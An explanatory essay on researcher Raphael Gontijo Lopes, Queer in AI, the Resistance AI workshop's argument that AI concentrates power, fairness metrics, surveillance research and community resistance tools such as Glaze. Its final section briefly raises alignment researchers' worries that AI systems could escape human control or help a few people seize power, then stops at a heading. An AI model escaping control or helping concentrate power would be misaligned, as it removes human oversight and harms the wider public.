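# Raphael Gontijo Lopes on AI, concentrated power and whom AI serves

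## Who Gontijo Lopes is and what he has said

Raphael Gontijo Lopes, who often signs as Rapha, is a machine-learning researcher who co-founded Queer in AI, a volunteer organisation of queer AI researchers that runs workshops, socials and support programmes. In December 2020, while working at Google, he helped organise the Resistance AI workshop, whose organisers said that AI research was moving power towards governments and companies. Two years later, OpenAI credited him as one of the makers of ChatGPT.

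Both episodes bear on a wider argument about concentration of power, which here means the use of AI to put control over decisions, resources or force in few hands. Critics of the technology industry have long made one version of the argument on behalf of the communities that AI systems harm. Alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend, have made another, in which a few people use AI to take or keep control. Gontijo Lopes put his name to the critics' version. Few of his own words on the subject are on record, so working out what he thinks requires keeping track of who wrote which sentence.

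### From Georgia Tech to OpenAI

Gontijo Lopes studied at Georgia Tech's College of Computing. In his second year he joined the Agency, a student group for networking and discussion about AI, according to *Queer in AI Fosters Inclusion in the Research Community*, a Georgia Tech news article from June 2019. By June 2019 he had graduated and become a Google AI Resident, with a fixed-term post in the company's training programme for researchers. In 2020 he was a research associate at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups.

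His technical field there was computer vision, which gets computers to extract information from images and video. He worked on robustness, which is whether a model still performs well when its inputs differ from the ones it learned from. For example, a classifier is not robust if it recognises dogs in clean photographs but fails when the photographs are blurred or grainy.

He shares the title of founder of Queer in AI with William Agnew, then a doctoral student at the University of Washington, and he worked on the group's workshops at several of the field's main conferences from 2018 on. He was also an organiser of the Radical AI Network, a decentralised network of researchers critical of how AI distributes power.

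OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 (HISTORY.com, *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released*, 2025). In its announcement, OpenAI (2022) thanked more than eighty people by name, with "Rapha Gontijo Lopes" eleventh on the list, but did not describe their jobs. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), on the language model that followed, groups staff by task. It lists him as a core contributor for "synthetic data", training examples produced by a model instead of a person, within the reinforcement learning and alignment group. It also lists him under dataset contributions, model safety, ChatGPT evaluations, and the infrastructure for model-graded evaluation, in which one model marks another's answers.

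OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a safety document for a model that handles speech and images as well as text, lists him as a core contributor on language. OpenAI's credits for o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, list him as a contributor to reasoning research. None of these documents gives his job title or establishes where he works today.

### The 2019 interview

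The Georgia Tech article, which Tess Malone posted on 27 June 2019, is the best direct evidence of his views. It mixes his quoted words with paraphrase, and the quotations are the stronger evidence.

His reason for starting Queer in AI is given in paraphrase. As a gay Latino man, he did not feel welcome at AI conferences, where it was hard to find other queer people and even harder to find a nuanced discussion of gender in datasets. After attending the 2017 Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest in machine learning, he realised that the field had no group for queer researchers. In his first quoted remark, he said that many researchers lack the community that queer people from cities have, and that a visible group might keep a conference from being one more place where they feel they don't belong.

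He then turned from the people in the field to the work itself. "There are some implicit assumptions about the things we do in AI," he said, and he thought it important to challenge and reconsider them. He did not list the assumptions. But just before the quotation, Malone discusses gender in language processing and people whom datasets erase because they do not fit the gender binary, so he very likely had assumptions of that sort in mind.

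Suppose a dataset has a gender column that accepts only two values. A non-binary person is then either mislabeled or left out. An engineer checking a model for bias might compute a fairness metric, a number that compares how the model treats different groups, such as the gap between its error rates for men and women. The metric can be perfect even if the model fails everyone the column left out, because the check relies on the same assumption as the data. Malone opens the article by asking whether sorting data by gender might itself be part of the problem, a question she attributes to the group. Gontijo Lopes himself is quoted only on the general point about assumptions.

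He came closest to the subject of power when he said he hoped machine-learning systems would not become "another force of oppression in society". The word "another" implies that society already has such forces. He was expressing an aim, and did not say whether machine learning had become one of them by 2019. He added that "we're positive about its future", where "its" most naturally means machine learning, though the grammar is loose. These remarks are much milder than the text he co-signed eighteen months later, which treats the harm as already under way.

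He went on to praise the "awesome people" whose research deals with "fairness and justice in AI and radical AI". He didn't define "radical AI", but he put it next to fairness research, as work by allies, which matters for reading the later texts. He also said that Queer in AI was lifting those voices and raising awareness of fairness and accountability. He spoke as a supporter of fairness research, so any claim that he was a critic of it needs other evidence.

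Two features of the interview limit what can be concluded from it. He says "we" through most of it, as the representative of an organisation, so some of the optimism may reflect how the organisation presents itself in public. It is also a university's article about a successful graduate, and interviewers for such articles seldom ask hard questions. In his quoted remarks, he never discusses who owns AI systems, what companies should be allowed to do with them, or his employer at the time, Google.

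### What he signed, and where he spoke

Most of what people might attribute to Gontijo Lopes comes from collective statements, which are texts issued by a group that includes him. We can tell from them what he endorsed, but not what he wrote. His endorsement is evidence of his views, since nobody has to lend their name to a workshop. But a group text is usually a compromise, and a signatory may care a great deal about one paragraph and merely tolerate the next.

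The statement most directly about power is the Resistance AI text of December 2020. According to its abstract, AI research "has been concentrating power in the hands of governments and companies" and away from marginalised communities. Gontijo Lopes is seventh of the fourteen organisers listed in NeurIPS's *Resistance AI Workshop* (2020). On their own site, the organisers set the goal of building systems that "shift power to the people" (Resistance AI Workshop, 2020). The site does not indicate who drafted what.

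A second text dates from the same week. NeurIPS (2020) lists four organisers of that year's Queer in AI workshop: Gontijo Lopes, Luke Stark, Melvin Selim Atay and ST John. In their abstract, they place the meeting amid a pandemic, uprisings against police brutality and economic injustice, and climate breakdown, and argue that these "militate against business as usual" in the field. They ask participants for "a radical spirit" in both their research and their activism, and urge them to defend the rights of queer people and everyone else. Because it has four names on it rather than fourteen, this abstract is probably closer to his own views than the Resistance AI text is. It is also much vaguer about power and does not mention companies. The accompanying mission statement raises a more specific danger, that classification technologies could "out and target queer people".

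The third collective statement is the paper on Queer in AI by Sutherland, Locatelli and colleagues (2023), which opens with the warning that queer people face an uncertain future as AI becomes more widespread and invasive. Gontijo Lopes is one of more than forty authors, so the paper is weak evidence of any one author's opinions. It is useful here mainly for its date, March 2023.

Two public appearances rank below these texts as evidence. He gave *Opening Remarks* (Gontijo Lopes, 2019) at NeurIPS on 9 December 2019, presumably to open that year's Queer in AI workshop, which he helped organise. The public listing gives the title, the date and his name but no transcript, so the talk is evidence only of his role.

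The other gap, a more frustrating one, is what he said on a 45-minute panel at the 2020 Queer in AI workshop, titled "What Are We Going to Do About Computer Vision?" Agnew moderated, and the other panellists were Emily Denton of Google, Jevan Hutson of the University of Washington's law school and Morgan Klaus Scheuerman of the University of Colorado Boulder. This was his most promising occasion to discuss power and his own work together, because computer vision was his speciality and is also the technology behind systems that try to read a person's identity from a face. The schedule that NeurIPS published links a video to the workshop's first keynote but none to the panel. The title suggests that the organisers saw a problem that called for action, but he might have argued for better datasets, for a ban on some uses, or for leaving the field alone.

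### What the ChatGPT credit shows

The credit shows that he helped build the product that made OpenAI famous, and the GPT-4 report indicates what kind of work he did at the company. To train the chatbot, OpenAI first had human trainers write conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and it trained a model to imitate them. Trainers then ranked alternative replies from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to build a second model, called a reward model, that predicts which reply people would prefer. It then used reinforcement learning to push the chatbot towards replies that scored well, and repeated the process several times.

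The ranking step is an obvious concern for someone worried about centralised AI, because a single company arranged for the rankings that would shape answers for a vast public. Gontijo Lopes's listed work on datasets and evaluations was at least close to this process, but he is not known to have commented on the concern.

He was already on Google's staff when he co-signed a text against AI that concentrates power in companies, so the fact that he was building a leading company's flagship product within two years does not by itself show a change of mind. The Resistance AI organisers were open about such ties. In a joint statement quoted in VentureBeat's *AI Weekly NeurIPS 2020 and the hope for change*, they wrote that "many of us are adjacent to big tech and academia" and that they wanted to do better. Apple, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft were among the sponsors of the Queer in AI workshop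 that same week. If a job at a large AI company were incompatible with the views in those texts, the conflict would have begun in 2020 at the latest.

Research on the robustness of vision models is some distance from any one product, whereas ChatGPT is a service that one company owns and runs, and it soon became the fastest-growing technology product in history, according to HISTORY.com. By the Resistance AI text's own standards, work on ChatGPT contributes more directly to what the text opposes than robustness research does. It is fair to criticize the fit between his signature and the job, but that criticism doesn't establish how he saw the matter himself.

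Two facts offer weak support for the charitable view that Gontijo Lopes joined OpenAI to reform it from within. He was one of 26 people whom OpenAI listed under model safety for GPT-4, but the safety work in the GPT-4 report is largely about making bad behaviour harder to elicit from the model, which does not change who controls it. The ChatGPT announcement also included a contest for user feedback on harmful outputs. OpenAI said the contest was partly inspired by a report on "bug bounties" for algorithmic harms, published by the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI. But nothing connects him personally to the contest, and his core role was synthetic data.

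The Queer in AI paper appeared in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's launch and in the same month as the GPT-4 report. He was therefore credited that month on both a community's warning about invasive AI and the most prominent AI model of the day. This counts somewhat against the idea that he had broken with his earlier commitments. How much is hard to judge, since a paper with that many authors takes a long time to put together and he may have written his share before he joined OpenAI. He could have had the same credits whether he had dropped his 2020 views or still held all of them. Without a statement from him about why he took the job, there isn't enough evidence to infer either a change of mind or a plan to reform from inside.

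## The argument that AI shifts power, and why fairness is not enough

The organisers of the Resistance AI workshop made their argument in a one-paragraph collective statement, worded slightly differently in the NeurIPS programme and on the workshop's site. A reader could accept some steps of the argument and reject others.

### The argument, step by step

The organisers begin by denying that AI research produces neutral tools. They don't explain what a neutral tool would be, but their claim is easiest to defend if it is about who can use the results. Anyone can read a paper on matching faces, but a police force that already has cameras, mugshots and the authority to make arrests will get far more out of it than a person walking past the cameras.

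The organisers then claim that AI research has moved power to governments and companies. This doesn't follow from their denial of neutrality, since a tool that isn't neutral could also favour the weak. The claim needs evidence, but they offer none in the paragraph, saying only that the trend has become "increasingly clear".

Quoting the Black feminist scholar Angela Davis, for whom being radical means "grasping things at the root", the organisers locate the root problem in power. In the programme's version of the text, the problem is how technology "is used to rearrange power", while in the version on the NeurIPS workshop's site it is that "technology rearranges power". The organisers never choose between these readings. If the problem is how technology is used, the same research could do good if other people used it, but if some technologies shift power whoever holds them, researchers have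 a reason not to build them at all.

The wording probably comes partly from cryptography. Earlier in 2020, Seeta Peña Gangadharan and Seda Gürses looked back on CRAFT, a programme of critical sessions they had chaired at the main research conference on algorithmic fairness. They quoted the cryptographer Phil Rogaway, who wrote that "cryptography rearranges power" because it determines who can do what, and that this gives the field a moral side. They thought the same was true of machine learning. Gangadharan spoke at the Resistance AI workshop that December.

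The organisers conclude that researchers should oppose any AI that "centralizes power into the hands of the few", and should invent systems that give power to the people. They ask researchers to find tactics for their own work, and don't call for a law or for the break-up of any company. They therefore assume, without saying so, that researchers' choices affect who ends up with power. This is doubtful for a single engineer, because an employer can usually give a refused project to someone else, but it is more plausible for a large group acting together.

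### The workshop of 11 December 2020

The workshop ran online for ten and a half hours. Most of its fourteen listed organisers were doctoral students, and several had ties to large companies. Gontijo Lopes was at Google Brain, where Elliot Creager was a student researcher. Sayash Kapoor was a software engineer at Facebook, and Ramon Vilarino worked on credit scoring at Experian.

Suzanne Kite, an Oglala Lakota artist, opened the day, and participants began by listing their hopes and concerns about AI. Two one-hour panels, both titled "Tensions & Cultivating Resistance AI", followed at different times. Abeba Birhane, a doctoral student in cognitive science, and Timnit Gebru, a co-founder of Black in AI, sat on one, and Gangadharan sat on the other. The day also included a roundtable on Indigenous protocols and AI. The organisers had promised to invite almost exclusively Black women and Indigenous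 speakers, whom they described as leaders in the field left out of the conversation.

In a 55-minute session near the end, called "Making Tactics and Commitments", participants were to turn the argument into changes in their own work. The timetable doesn't record what anyone committed to, so it is hard to tell whether the day changed anybody's research. The programme lists Gontijo Lopes as an organiser, but not as a speaker or panellist.

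### Kalluri's essay and the limit of fairness

Pratyusha Kalluri, another of the organisers, had published a closely related essay in Nature earlier that year, "Don't ask if artificial intelligence is good or fair, ask how it shifts power". According to the summary in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020), Kalluri argued that AI systems shift control over decisions from the people whose data they use to concentrated interests. The essay also questioned words like "fair" and "transparent", which can help an institution look ethical while it changes little. Kalluri warned that a field that believes it is neutral builds systems that "sanctify the status quo". The essay ended by calling on researchers to expose systems that concentrate power and to build new ones with the communities affected. This is so close to the workshop's conclusion that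 Kalluri very likely influenced the text.

Gontijo Lopes had worked with Kalluri before, helping to organise the Radical AI Network, which Kalluri co-created. Under *Highlighted publications*, Kalluri also lists a 2020 session on "radical futures" at the fairness conference with Creager and an "R. Lopes", who is almost certainly Gontijo Lopes. He probably knew the essay's argument well, but the argument is Kalluri's, and Gontijo Lopes had treated fairness researchers as allies in his Georgia Tech interview a year earlier.

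These positions are compatible if fairness is worth having but leaves something out. Kalluri's own career suggests as much, since the same list includes a 2019 technical paper on a method for making machine learning fairer. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) lists several definitions of fairness that researchers use. One requires that groups receive good outcomes at similar rates, another that the same score mean the same thing for members of each group, and another that the system treat similar individuals alike. All of them compare the people whom a system judges with one another and not with the institution that runs it, so even a perfect result on every definition would not show how much power that institution has gained.

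Birhane, Ruane and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* that "debiasing" a dataset can do harm by creating the illusion that the problem is solved, which weakens the motive to look for its causes. They cite Kalluri's essay for the alternative of judging ethical work by whether it shifts power from the most to the least powerful.

### An invented example, and some real ones

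Suppose, as an invented example, that police use facial recognition to scan 10,000 people in each of two groups, and that nobody scanned is on the watchlist. The software wrongly flags 10 people (0.1%) in the first group and 100 (1%) in the second. After complaints, the supplier improves the software, and the police now wrongly flag 10 people in each group.

The gap between the two error rates, which is the fairness metric here, has fallen to zero. Ninety people have been spared a wrongful stop or worse, all of them in the group for which the software used to make more errors. The police now have a better tool, but they still scan all 20,000 people and decide where to put the cameras and whose face goes on the watchlist.

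The metric also gives the same result however the supplier closes the gap. If the supplier had made the software worse for the first group, so that both rates stood at 1%, the gap would still be zero, but 200 people would be wrongly flagged. Better software may also encourage wider use. At a rate of 0.1%, the police would have to scan 110,000 people to produce the 110 false matches they started with. They could therefore scan more than five times as many people as before and still report fewer errors and no gap between the groups.

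The same problem has occurred in British policing. In November 2026 the police inspectorate for England and Wales reported on software that searches stored images for a suspect's face. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays coverage in The Guardian, notes that the software wrongly flags people from ethnic minorities more often. Inspectors also found that some investigators didn't know a match was a lead, not evidence. Equal error rates would help with the bias but wouldn't stop officers from trusting the software too much.

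In South Wales, a disparity arose before the software ran, when officers chose whom to scan. People from ethnic minorities made up 24% of those chosen for face scans by smartphone in 2025, but only about 7% of the local population, according to figures in Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026). An audit of error rates alone would have missed this because it would not examine how officers chose people to scan. Population share is a crude benchmark, but minorities' share of arrests in the area was also well below 24%, at 11%.

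In the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the British government promised new laws and an independent watchdog to ensure that police use the technology "fairly and safely". A watchdog that could halt a deployment would take some control away from the police, which reducing the software's errors would not do. But the government assumes in the announcement that police will keep using facial recognition, so whether to scan at all is largely settled before the watchdog starts work.

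### What surveillance patents can and cannot show

The workshop's historical claim needed evidence, and two of its organisers, Kalluri and William Agnew, later looked for it. In 2025 they and colleagues including Birhane published a study in Nature, which Nature Asia lists under the title *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology*. Gontijo Lopes was not an author.

The researchers collected more than 19,000 papers from one long-running computer-vision conference, covering 1990 to 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cited them. They traced which papers had contributed to surveillance-related patents. The number of such papers rose fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s, according to the press release in Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*. The United States and China produced far more of them than any other country. Among institutions, Microsoft produced the most,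 ahead of Carnegie Mellon University and MIT, according to Trinity College Dublin, where Birhane works.

The team also read a random sample of 100 papers and patents by hand. In that sample, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about humans, such as their faces, their everyday activities, or the homes and streets they occupy. The team read them by hand partly because of the field's jargon, according to 404 Media's *How the Surveillance AI Pipeline Literally Objectifies Human Beings*, which covered an earlier version of the paper. Computer-vision researchers use "object" for anything a system can pick out in an image, including a person, so a paper on "object detection" may be about detecting people. Myra Cheng, one of the authors, said this usage makes it easier for researchers to separate a method from its consequences for people.

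Birhane concluded that the field's surveillance is "pervasive and normalised", contrary to the common view that only a small part of the research does harm. The numbers support the narrower conclusion that most of this work concerns people. A sample of 100 is too small to give precise percentages, but it leaves little doubt about that majority. The larger problem is that "data about humans" covers much more than surveillance. For example, a car has to detect pedestrians to brake for them, and medical software has to detect patients to check how they walk.

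The patent links are also limited as evidence. A citation shows that someone thought a paper was relevant to an invention, but the invention might have come about without it. Many patents never become products, and a patent doesn't show whether a police force or company ever used the technology on anyone. Part of the fivefold rise must also come from the growth of computer vision itself. The data come from one conference and end in 2020, so they aren't evidence about chatbots.

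The study is therefore good evidence that computer-vision research is useful to those who want to watch people, which supports the claim that AI is not neutral. It is weaker evidence that power has shifted, because that depends on who uses the technology and what they can do with it. Cases like the British ones come closer to showing a shift, but they are few and concern only the police.

Gontijo Lopes's own work on the robustness of vision models also shows how hard it is to sort research by its purpose. The British inspectors found that some users were searching with blurred photographs, which made the matches less reliable. Robustness research aims to remove that weakness in both medical scanners and police databases, so a more robust model should also cope better with poor footage of a suspect. Nothing indicates that any police force used his work, but neither he nor anyone else could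 have limited its benefits to medical scanners.

### Whether fairness audits and wide access spread power

The case against fairness can easily be overstated. In the invented example, 90 people would have good reason to care about the metric. In South Wales, campaigners obtained the figures under freedom-of-information law, and the force responded that the figures raised "concerns about disproportionality" and that it was reviewing its approach. The force's review of itself is a modest result, but without the comparison between groups it would have had less to answer for. Birhane and colleagues criticize abstract fairness, but they also credit landmark studies of biased systems with exposing real harms.

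Fairness methods can even help the weaker side in a dispute. Someone who challenges a discriminatory model may have to show that a less discriminatory alternative existed, one that worked about as well with a smaller gap between groups. To find out, an expert would normally train many large models and work out the best available trade-off between accuracy and fairness. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) explains that claimants often can't do this because they lack the money and the company denies them access to its model and data. It proposes a scaling law, a formula for how results change as models grow, so that a claimant can estimate the trade-off without training a large model. By Kalluri's own test this is a good use of a fairness metric, since it gives some power to the people being judged with the model, who had little to begin with.

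A different objection is that AI spreads power by making capability cheap. At the same conference as the workshop, someone asked Chris Bishop, a Microsoft Research lab director, whether large technology companies' monopoly on infrastructure and talent was stifling innovation. According to VentureBeat, he replied that cloud computing lets developers rent computing power for less than it would cost to buy the hardware. Cheap chatbots have since strengthened the objection. A tenant who could never afford a lawyer can get help with a letter to the landlord, and a small charity can get software written. Open-weight models spread power further, because anyone can download their trained parameters and run and modify the models on their own machines. If power means being able to get things done, many people with little money now have more of it.

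The usual reply is that people can have access to a tool without controlling it. A developer who rents computing power from Microsoft depends on Microsoft's prices and terms. A person who uses a company's chatbot cannot decide what it will refuse to do, or stop the company from changing or withdrawing it. The company may also learn much more about its users than they learn about the company. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) treats this sort of imbalance as the form power in AI takes in practice, a matter of "who collects [information], who interprets it".

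Open-weight models are the hardest case for this reply. Once people have downloaded a model, they can retrain it to suit themselves, and its developer can't take it back. They still depend on a well-funded developer to release the next model, but their access to the one they already have comes close to control over it.

But even full control of a tool doesn't give people control over how others use the same tool. If residents of the invented city downloaded the software that the police use, they would still have no camera network, watchlist or power of arrest. Wide access helps people who use AI much more than it helps people on whom others use it. The workshop's argument is therefore most convincing about systems like facial recognition, and less convincing about a chatbot that millions of people choose to open.

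## Community-led alternatives and how Queer in AI has worked

The Resistance AI organisers asked researchers to build alternatives as well as to resist. By then Gontijo Lopes had spent at least two years helping to build one such alternative, Queer in AI, which is an organisation rather than an AI system. It is a useful test of participatory AI, meaning AI research or development in which the people affected take part in the decisions.

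### Origins and the 2019 survey

Sources disagree on when Queer in AI began. VentureBeat (2019) traced it to an informal meetup at NeurIPS in 2016. *Queer In AI* (Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues, March 2023), a paper Gontijo Lopes co-signed, puts the first meetup in 2017. The later date fits better with Georgia Tech's account, in which he had the idea for the group after the 2017 conference. Organised workshops began in 2018.

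Accounts of who founded Queer in AI also vary. On its site, the group calls Gontijo Lopes a co-founder and Natalia Bilenko, a data scientist, a "founding organizer". VentureBeat gave Gontijo Lopes that second title. Agnew also has a claim to being a founder. Gontijo Lopes was therefore one of several people who started the group, and others did much of its later work.

Gontijo Lopes opened Queer in AI's NeurIPS workshop in December 2019 by presenting the latest survey of its community. This was probably the talk listed as *Opening Remarks*, a little of which VentureBeat reported. On a scale from 0 (not welcome) to 5 (welcome), respondents rated AI conferences 3 on average. Sixty per cent had been the target of derogatory jokes, 20% had feared for their safety, and 20% said that colleagues treated them as the resident authority on queer issues. Many lived in or came from places where they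 could not safely be open. To Gontijo Lopes, this showed the importance of "creating a safe space for those people to be themselves". His point was about safety and belonging, not about who controls AI. But some of the research at the workshop concerned power, including how to design systems that "shift power to the powerless", a year before the Resistance AI workshop.

About 350 people had attended the group's events, and just over 100 of them answered the survey. Those who chose to answer may differ from those who didn't, but their replies still set a minimum. If 60 of 100 respondents had been the target of jokes, then at least 17% of the 350 had been. If all the non-respondents had been targets too, the figure would be 89%. For people who had feared for their safety, the same calculation gives a range of 6% to 77%, and the low end is still about 20 people in a small community. The survey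 can't show whether queer researchers fare worse than their colleagues, because it didn't include those colleagues, and it also missed anyone who felt too unwelcome to attend.

Changes between years are even harder to interpret. The share who said the law affirmed their rights and people almost always supported them fell from about half in 2018 to about a third in 2019. Attitudes may have worsened, but the group may also have attracted more people from hostile countries. By 2022, members rated their welcome at AI conferences at 3.38 on a five-point scale, according to Ovalle and colleagues. If that scale ran from 1 to 5, as such scales usually do, 3.38 is about 60% of the way up, almost exactly where a 3 falls on the 2019 scale. Queer attendees rated the group's own workshops at 4.16.

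### How the group decides and what it does

For its first two years, Queer in AI had a president and officers. It dropped these roles because no one person or committee could represent all queer people, and because prominent queer organisers often attract harassment. By 2023 it had about 870 members across more than 47 countries and did most of its organising on Slack. Any member could read and join the discussions in 45 of its 49 active channels, while the other four dealt with personal information. People choose which projects to work on, with guidance from experienced "core organizers" and from paid administrators who serve for one year.

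Queer in AI's projects often start as complaints. For example, members objected on Slack to how conference registration forms asked about gender. Organisers raised this with the conferences, collected advice from members and other groups, and turned the advice into a guide to running events that are safe for queer people. Several conferences, including NeurIPS, changed their forms, although Ovalle and colleagues admit that few have adopted the whole guide.

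The group ran 13 workshops and 35 social events from 2017 to 2022. Its most expensive programme helps queer people apply to graduate school, where fees and compulsory tests can push one round of applications above $1,000. The volunteers who run it don't try to judge who deserves help, and they ask for little paperwork, since proving eligibility can force people to out themselves. From the autumn of 2020 to early 2023 it gave 160 people about $128,000 in total. Of the 46 who returned a feedback form, 40% said the money had saved them from skipping groceries or bills. The paper doesn't report how many won a place. It does concede that the aid ends up with rich universities and testing companies, and so props up the system that makes it necessary. The cap per person had risen from $750 to $1,250 in the programme's second year, but oSTEM and Queer in AI's *2023 oSTEM/Queer in AI Grad App Scholarship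 Application* (2023) put it back at $750. (oSTEM is the group's parent organisation.)

### Support, a say, and control

"Community-led" can mean that a group supports its own researchers, that it has a say in how other people build systems, or that it owns a system or can veto its use. Queer in AI has clearly succeeded in supporting its own researchers. Its fee programme and workshops do what they were meant to do, as far as the group's budget allows.

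Queer in AI has also gained influence, mostly over conferences and publishers. It helped establish procedures that let transgender authors change their names on old papers, and it built a tool that checks citations for outdated names, which the Association for Computational Linguistics added to its publishing system. Some of these changes took hard bargaining, including threats to withdraw the group's events. The group has had much less influence on AI systems themselves. *Bound by the Bounty*, by Dennler, Ovalle and colleagues, examines how queer communities could shape the evaluation of AI harms, but a developer can read an evaluation and change nothing.

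Queer in AI controls its own tool, its events and the use of its name, but it does not appear to own, or be able to stop, any AI system that other people use on queer people. Some language communities have gone further by creating datasets and models of their own languages, which lets them set terms for how others use those resources.

The group's founders expected support to lead to better systems eventually. In a 2019 text that lists Gontijo Lopes among four organisers, Queer in AI (2019) described talking about the problems and making queer people more visible as the "first step" towards more inclusive algorithms. Ovalle and colleagues defend a similar idea with examples from medicine, arguing that the profession might have responded faster to AIDS if more of its members had been openly queer, and noting that American psychiatry classified homosexuality as an illness until 1973. This is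 plausible, but pressure from activists produced the change in both cases, so the examples are better evidence for the value of pressure than for that of inclusion.

### Company money and the break with Google

Google was the group's largest sponsor in 2018, providing $7,500 of the group's $17,500 income. It gave $20,000 in each of the next two years. In return, sponsors could see the CVs of members who opted in, give short talks and run recruiting booths.

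On 10 May 2021, Black in AI, Queer in AI, and Widening NLP (2021) announced that they were ending their sponsorship relationship with Google. They condemned it for dismissing Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had led its Ethical AI team, and April Christina Curley, whom The Next Web (2021) described as a recruiter. The groups said Google had undermined inclusion and critical research, and had set "a dangerous precedent for what type of research, advocacy, and retaliation is permissible". Their objection was partly about the power a company has to dismiss critics it employs. They urged Google to allow research critical of its products and invited its leaders to a meeting.

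Gontijo Lopes's view of the decision is unknown. About a year later, Queer in AI's site still listed him as a Google Brain researcher and one of the group's core organisers, so he evidently left neither the group nor the company over it.

The refusal cost Queer in AI $20,000 a year. It could afford this because it had carried over about $131,000 from 2020, more than it spent in all of 2021. It also kept accepting $20,000 a year from DeepMind, which has the same parent company as Google. That weakens the gesture, although the dismissals were Google's, not DeepMind's.

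In 2022 companies supplied $78,000, about 73% of Queer in AI's new income. Ovalle and colleagues acknowledge that much of the group's money comes from technology companies they consider complicit in oppression. They argue that most members are students or early in their careers and can't give much, and that many public funders leave queer people out of their diversity programmes. The accounts partly support this argument. Without company money, the group would have taken in about $29,000 in 2022 and spent about $101,000. Its savings would have covered that gap for a little over two years. It could refuse any one sponsor, but it couldn't refuse them all and keep its programmes at that size for long.

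### Unpaid work and who speaks for the community

Volunteers do most of the work, and 70% of the organisers who answered a survey said they didn't have enough time for it. Only a quarter had received any recognition from a boss or academic supervisor. Some described exhaustion and anxiety. The group responded by paying two administrators, who cost $33,220 in 2022, a third of its spending. This relieves the volunteers, but it increases the need for sponsors and gives a few members more influence than the rest, which the group had abolished its officers to avoid.

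Unpaid work also affects who takes part, because people need spare time and a secure income to do it. The paper acknowledges that, as a result, women and lesbians are underrepresented among the organisers, meetings suit European and American time zones, and every activity requires English. A more basic limit is that nearly all the members study or work in AI. A queer person outed by a dating app has little way into the group unless they are also a researcher or engineer.

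Queer in AI avoids speaking for the entire queer community. In 2022 the organisers of EMNLP, a language-processing conference held in Abu Dhabi that year, asked the group to approve their safety measures. It declined, partly because approval would have meant speaking for that community. This was honest, and it kept the conference from using the group's name as cover. But refusing to speak for the community, though it makes Queer in AI trustworthy, also makes it hard for the group to exercise a veto on the community's behalf, which would be the strongest form of community control.

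### Resistance without permission

A company can also consult a community and then do what it had planned anyway, which critics call "participation washing". Ovalle and colleagues question whether marginalised communities should help companies design systems at all when those companies put profit before the communities' safety, and argue for "shifting power towards marginalized groups". As one example of exploitation, they cite a report that OpenAI exposed Kenyan workers to distressing material, without enough mental health support, to make ChatGPT less toxic.

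The passage is in the June 2023 version of the paper, which still lists Gontijo Lopes as an author. He may not have helped write it, but his listing is modest evidence that he was willing to be associated with the argument about power after ChatGPT's release, even when it was aimed at a product he had helped build.

In *Technologies of Resistance to AI* (2023), Agnew, McKee and colleagues look for methods that work without a company's cooperation. All eight authors were at Google DeepMind. Gontijo Lopes was not one of them, but two, Agnew and Jackie Kay, also co-wrote the Queer in AI paper. Agnew and colleagues judge a method by whose consent it needs, what knowledge or resources it takes, how quickly it works and how risky it is for the person using it. Fairness work and audits do badly on consent, because the owner of the model has to act on the findings. Organising needs consent only from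 the people harmed, but it is slow and exposes them to retaliation.

Agnew and colleagues' best example is Glaze, a standalone program that makes small changes to an artist's images so that an image generator trained on them can't copy the artist's style. Artists can use it immediately, without coding skills or anyone's permission. But it doesn't protect images that a developer has already collected, and most comparable tools still require expert knowledge. People could also use such tools to frustrate a beneficial system. Agnew and colleagues accept this risk in order to take decisions about AI away from a small elite. The risk is easier to accept for art generators than for software that detects fraud, for example.

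Most resistance involves no special software. The AI Resist List, a public database launched on 20 May 2026, collects lawsuits, strikes, campaigns and artworks as well as technical tools. Its compilers contacted every initiative before publication and included only those that consented, except for one person they couldn't reach, whose case a lawsuit documented. Molnar (2026) wrote *The World Is Already Resisting AI* as a member of one of the organisations behind the list.

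The entries differ greatly in what they achieved. A Japanese union asked a labour commission to make IBM disclose the AI data it used in setting wages, and the case ended in agreements that favoured the union and gave it some power over its employer. Residents of Quilicura, on the edge of Santiago, gained attention when they spent 12 hours posing as a chatbot and answered 25,000 prompts to make users think about the water and labour behind AI. A database of resistance can't show how often resistance works, and Molnar doesn't claim that it usually does. She wants affected people to be "ultimate decision-makers" rather than just be consulted, but Queer in AI has never been in a position to enforce a demand for that kind of control.

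### Queer in AI in 2025 and 2026

The group remains active, mainly in support and research. *Proceedings of the Queer in AI Workshop*, edited by Pranav, Valentine and colleagues (2025), contains six papers from a workshop that May. In December the group held an all-day event at NeurIPS in San Diego, according to NeurIPS's *Affinity Events* (2025), and joined Latinx in ML and Women in ML for another in Mexico City. Companies still sponsored the group after the break with Google, since its 2024 NeurIPS event included a *Sponsor Booth Networking Session* (NeurIPS, 2024). Queer in AI ran workshops at ICML every year from 2019 to 2022. ICML's *Affinity Events* (2026) does not list the group, though it may have met there informally.

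Queer in AI members' most relevant recent work on power was a session in Montreal on 25 June 2026 at FAccT, the main conference on algorithmic fairness. *Common Ground* (2026) lists several of them as organisers, alongside Elliot Creager, who had helped organise the Resistance AI workshop. Participants were to discuss how queer communities already respond to harm from recommendation and moderation systems, and to add what they learned to a public collection of strategies. Gontijo Lopes is not named as an organiser of any of these events.

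## How alignment researchers see concentrated power, and where the views part

Alignment researchers have long worried that AI systems might escape human control, and some now worry as much about the people who would control those systems. Their arguments partly resemble those in the Resistance AI text and partly conflict with them. There is no record of Gontijo Lopes joining this debate, so the alignment researchers' writing is not evidence of his views.

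### Taking power without helpers

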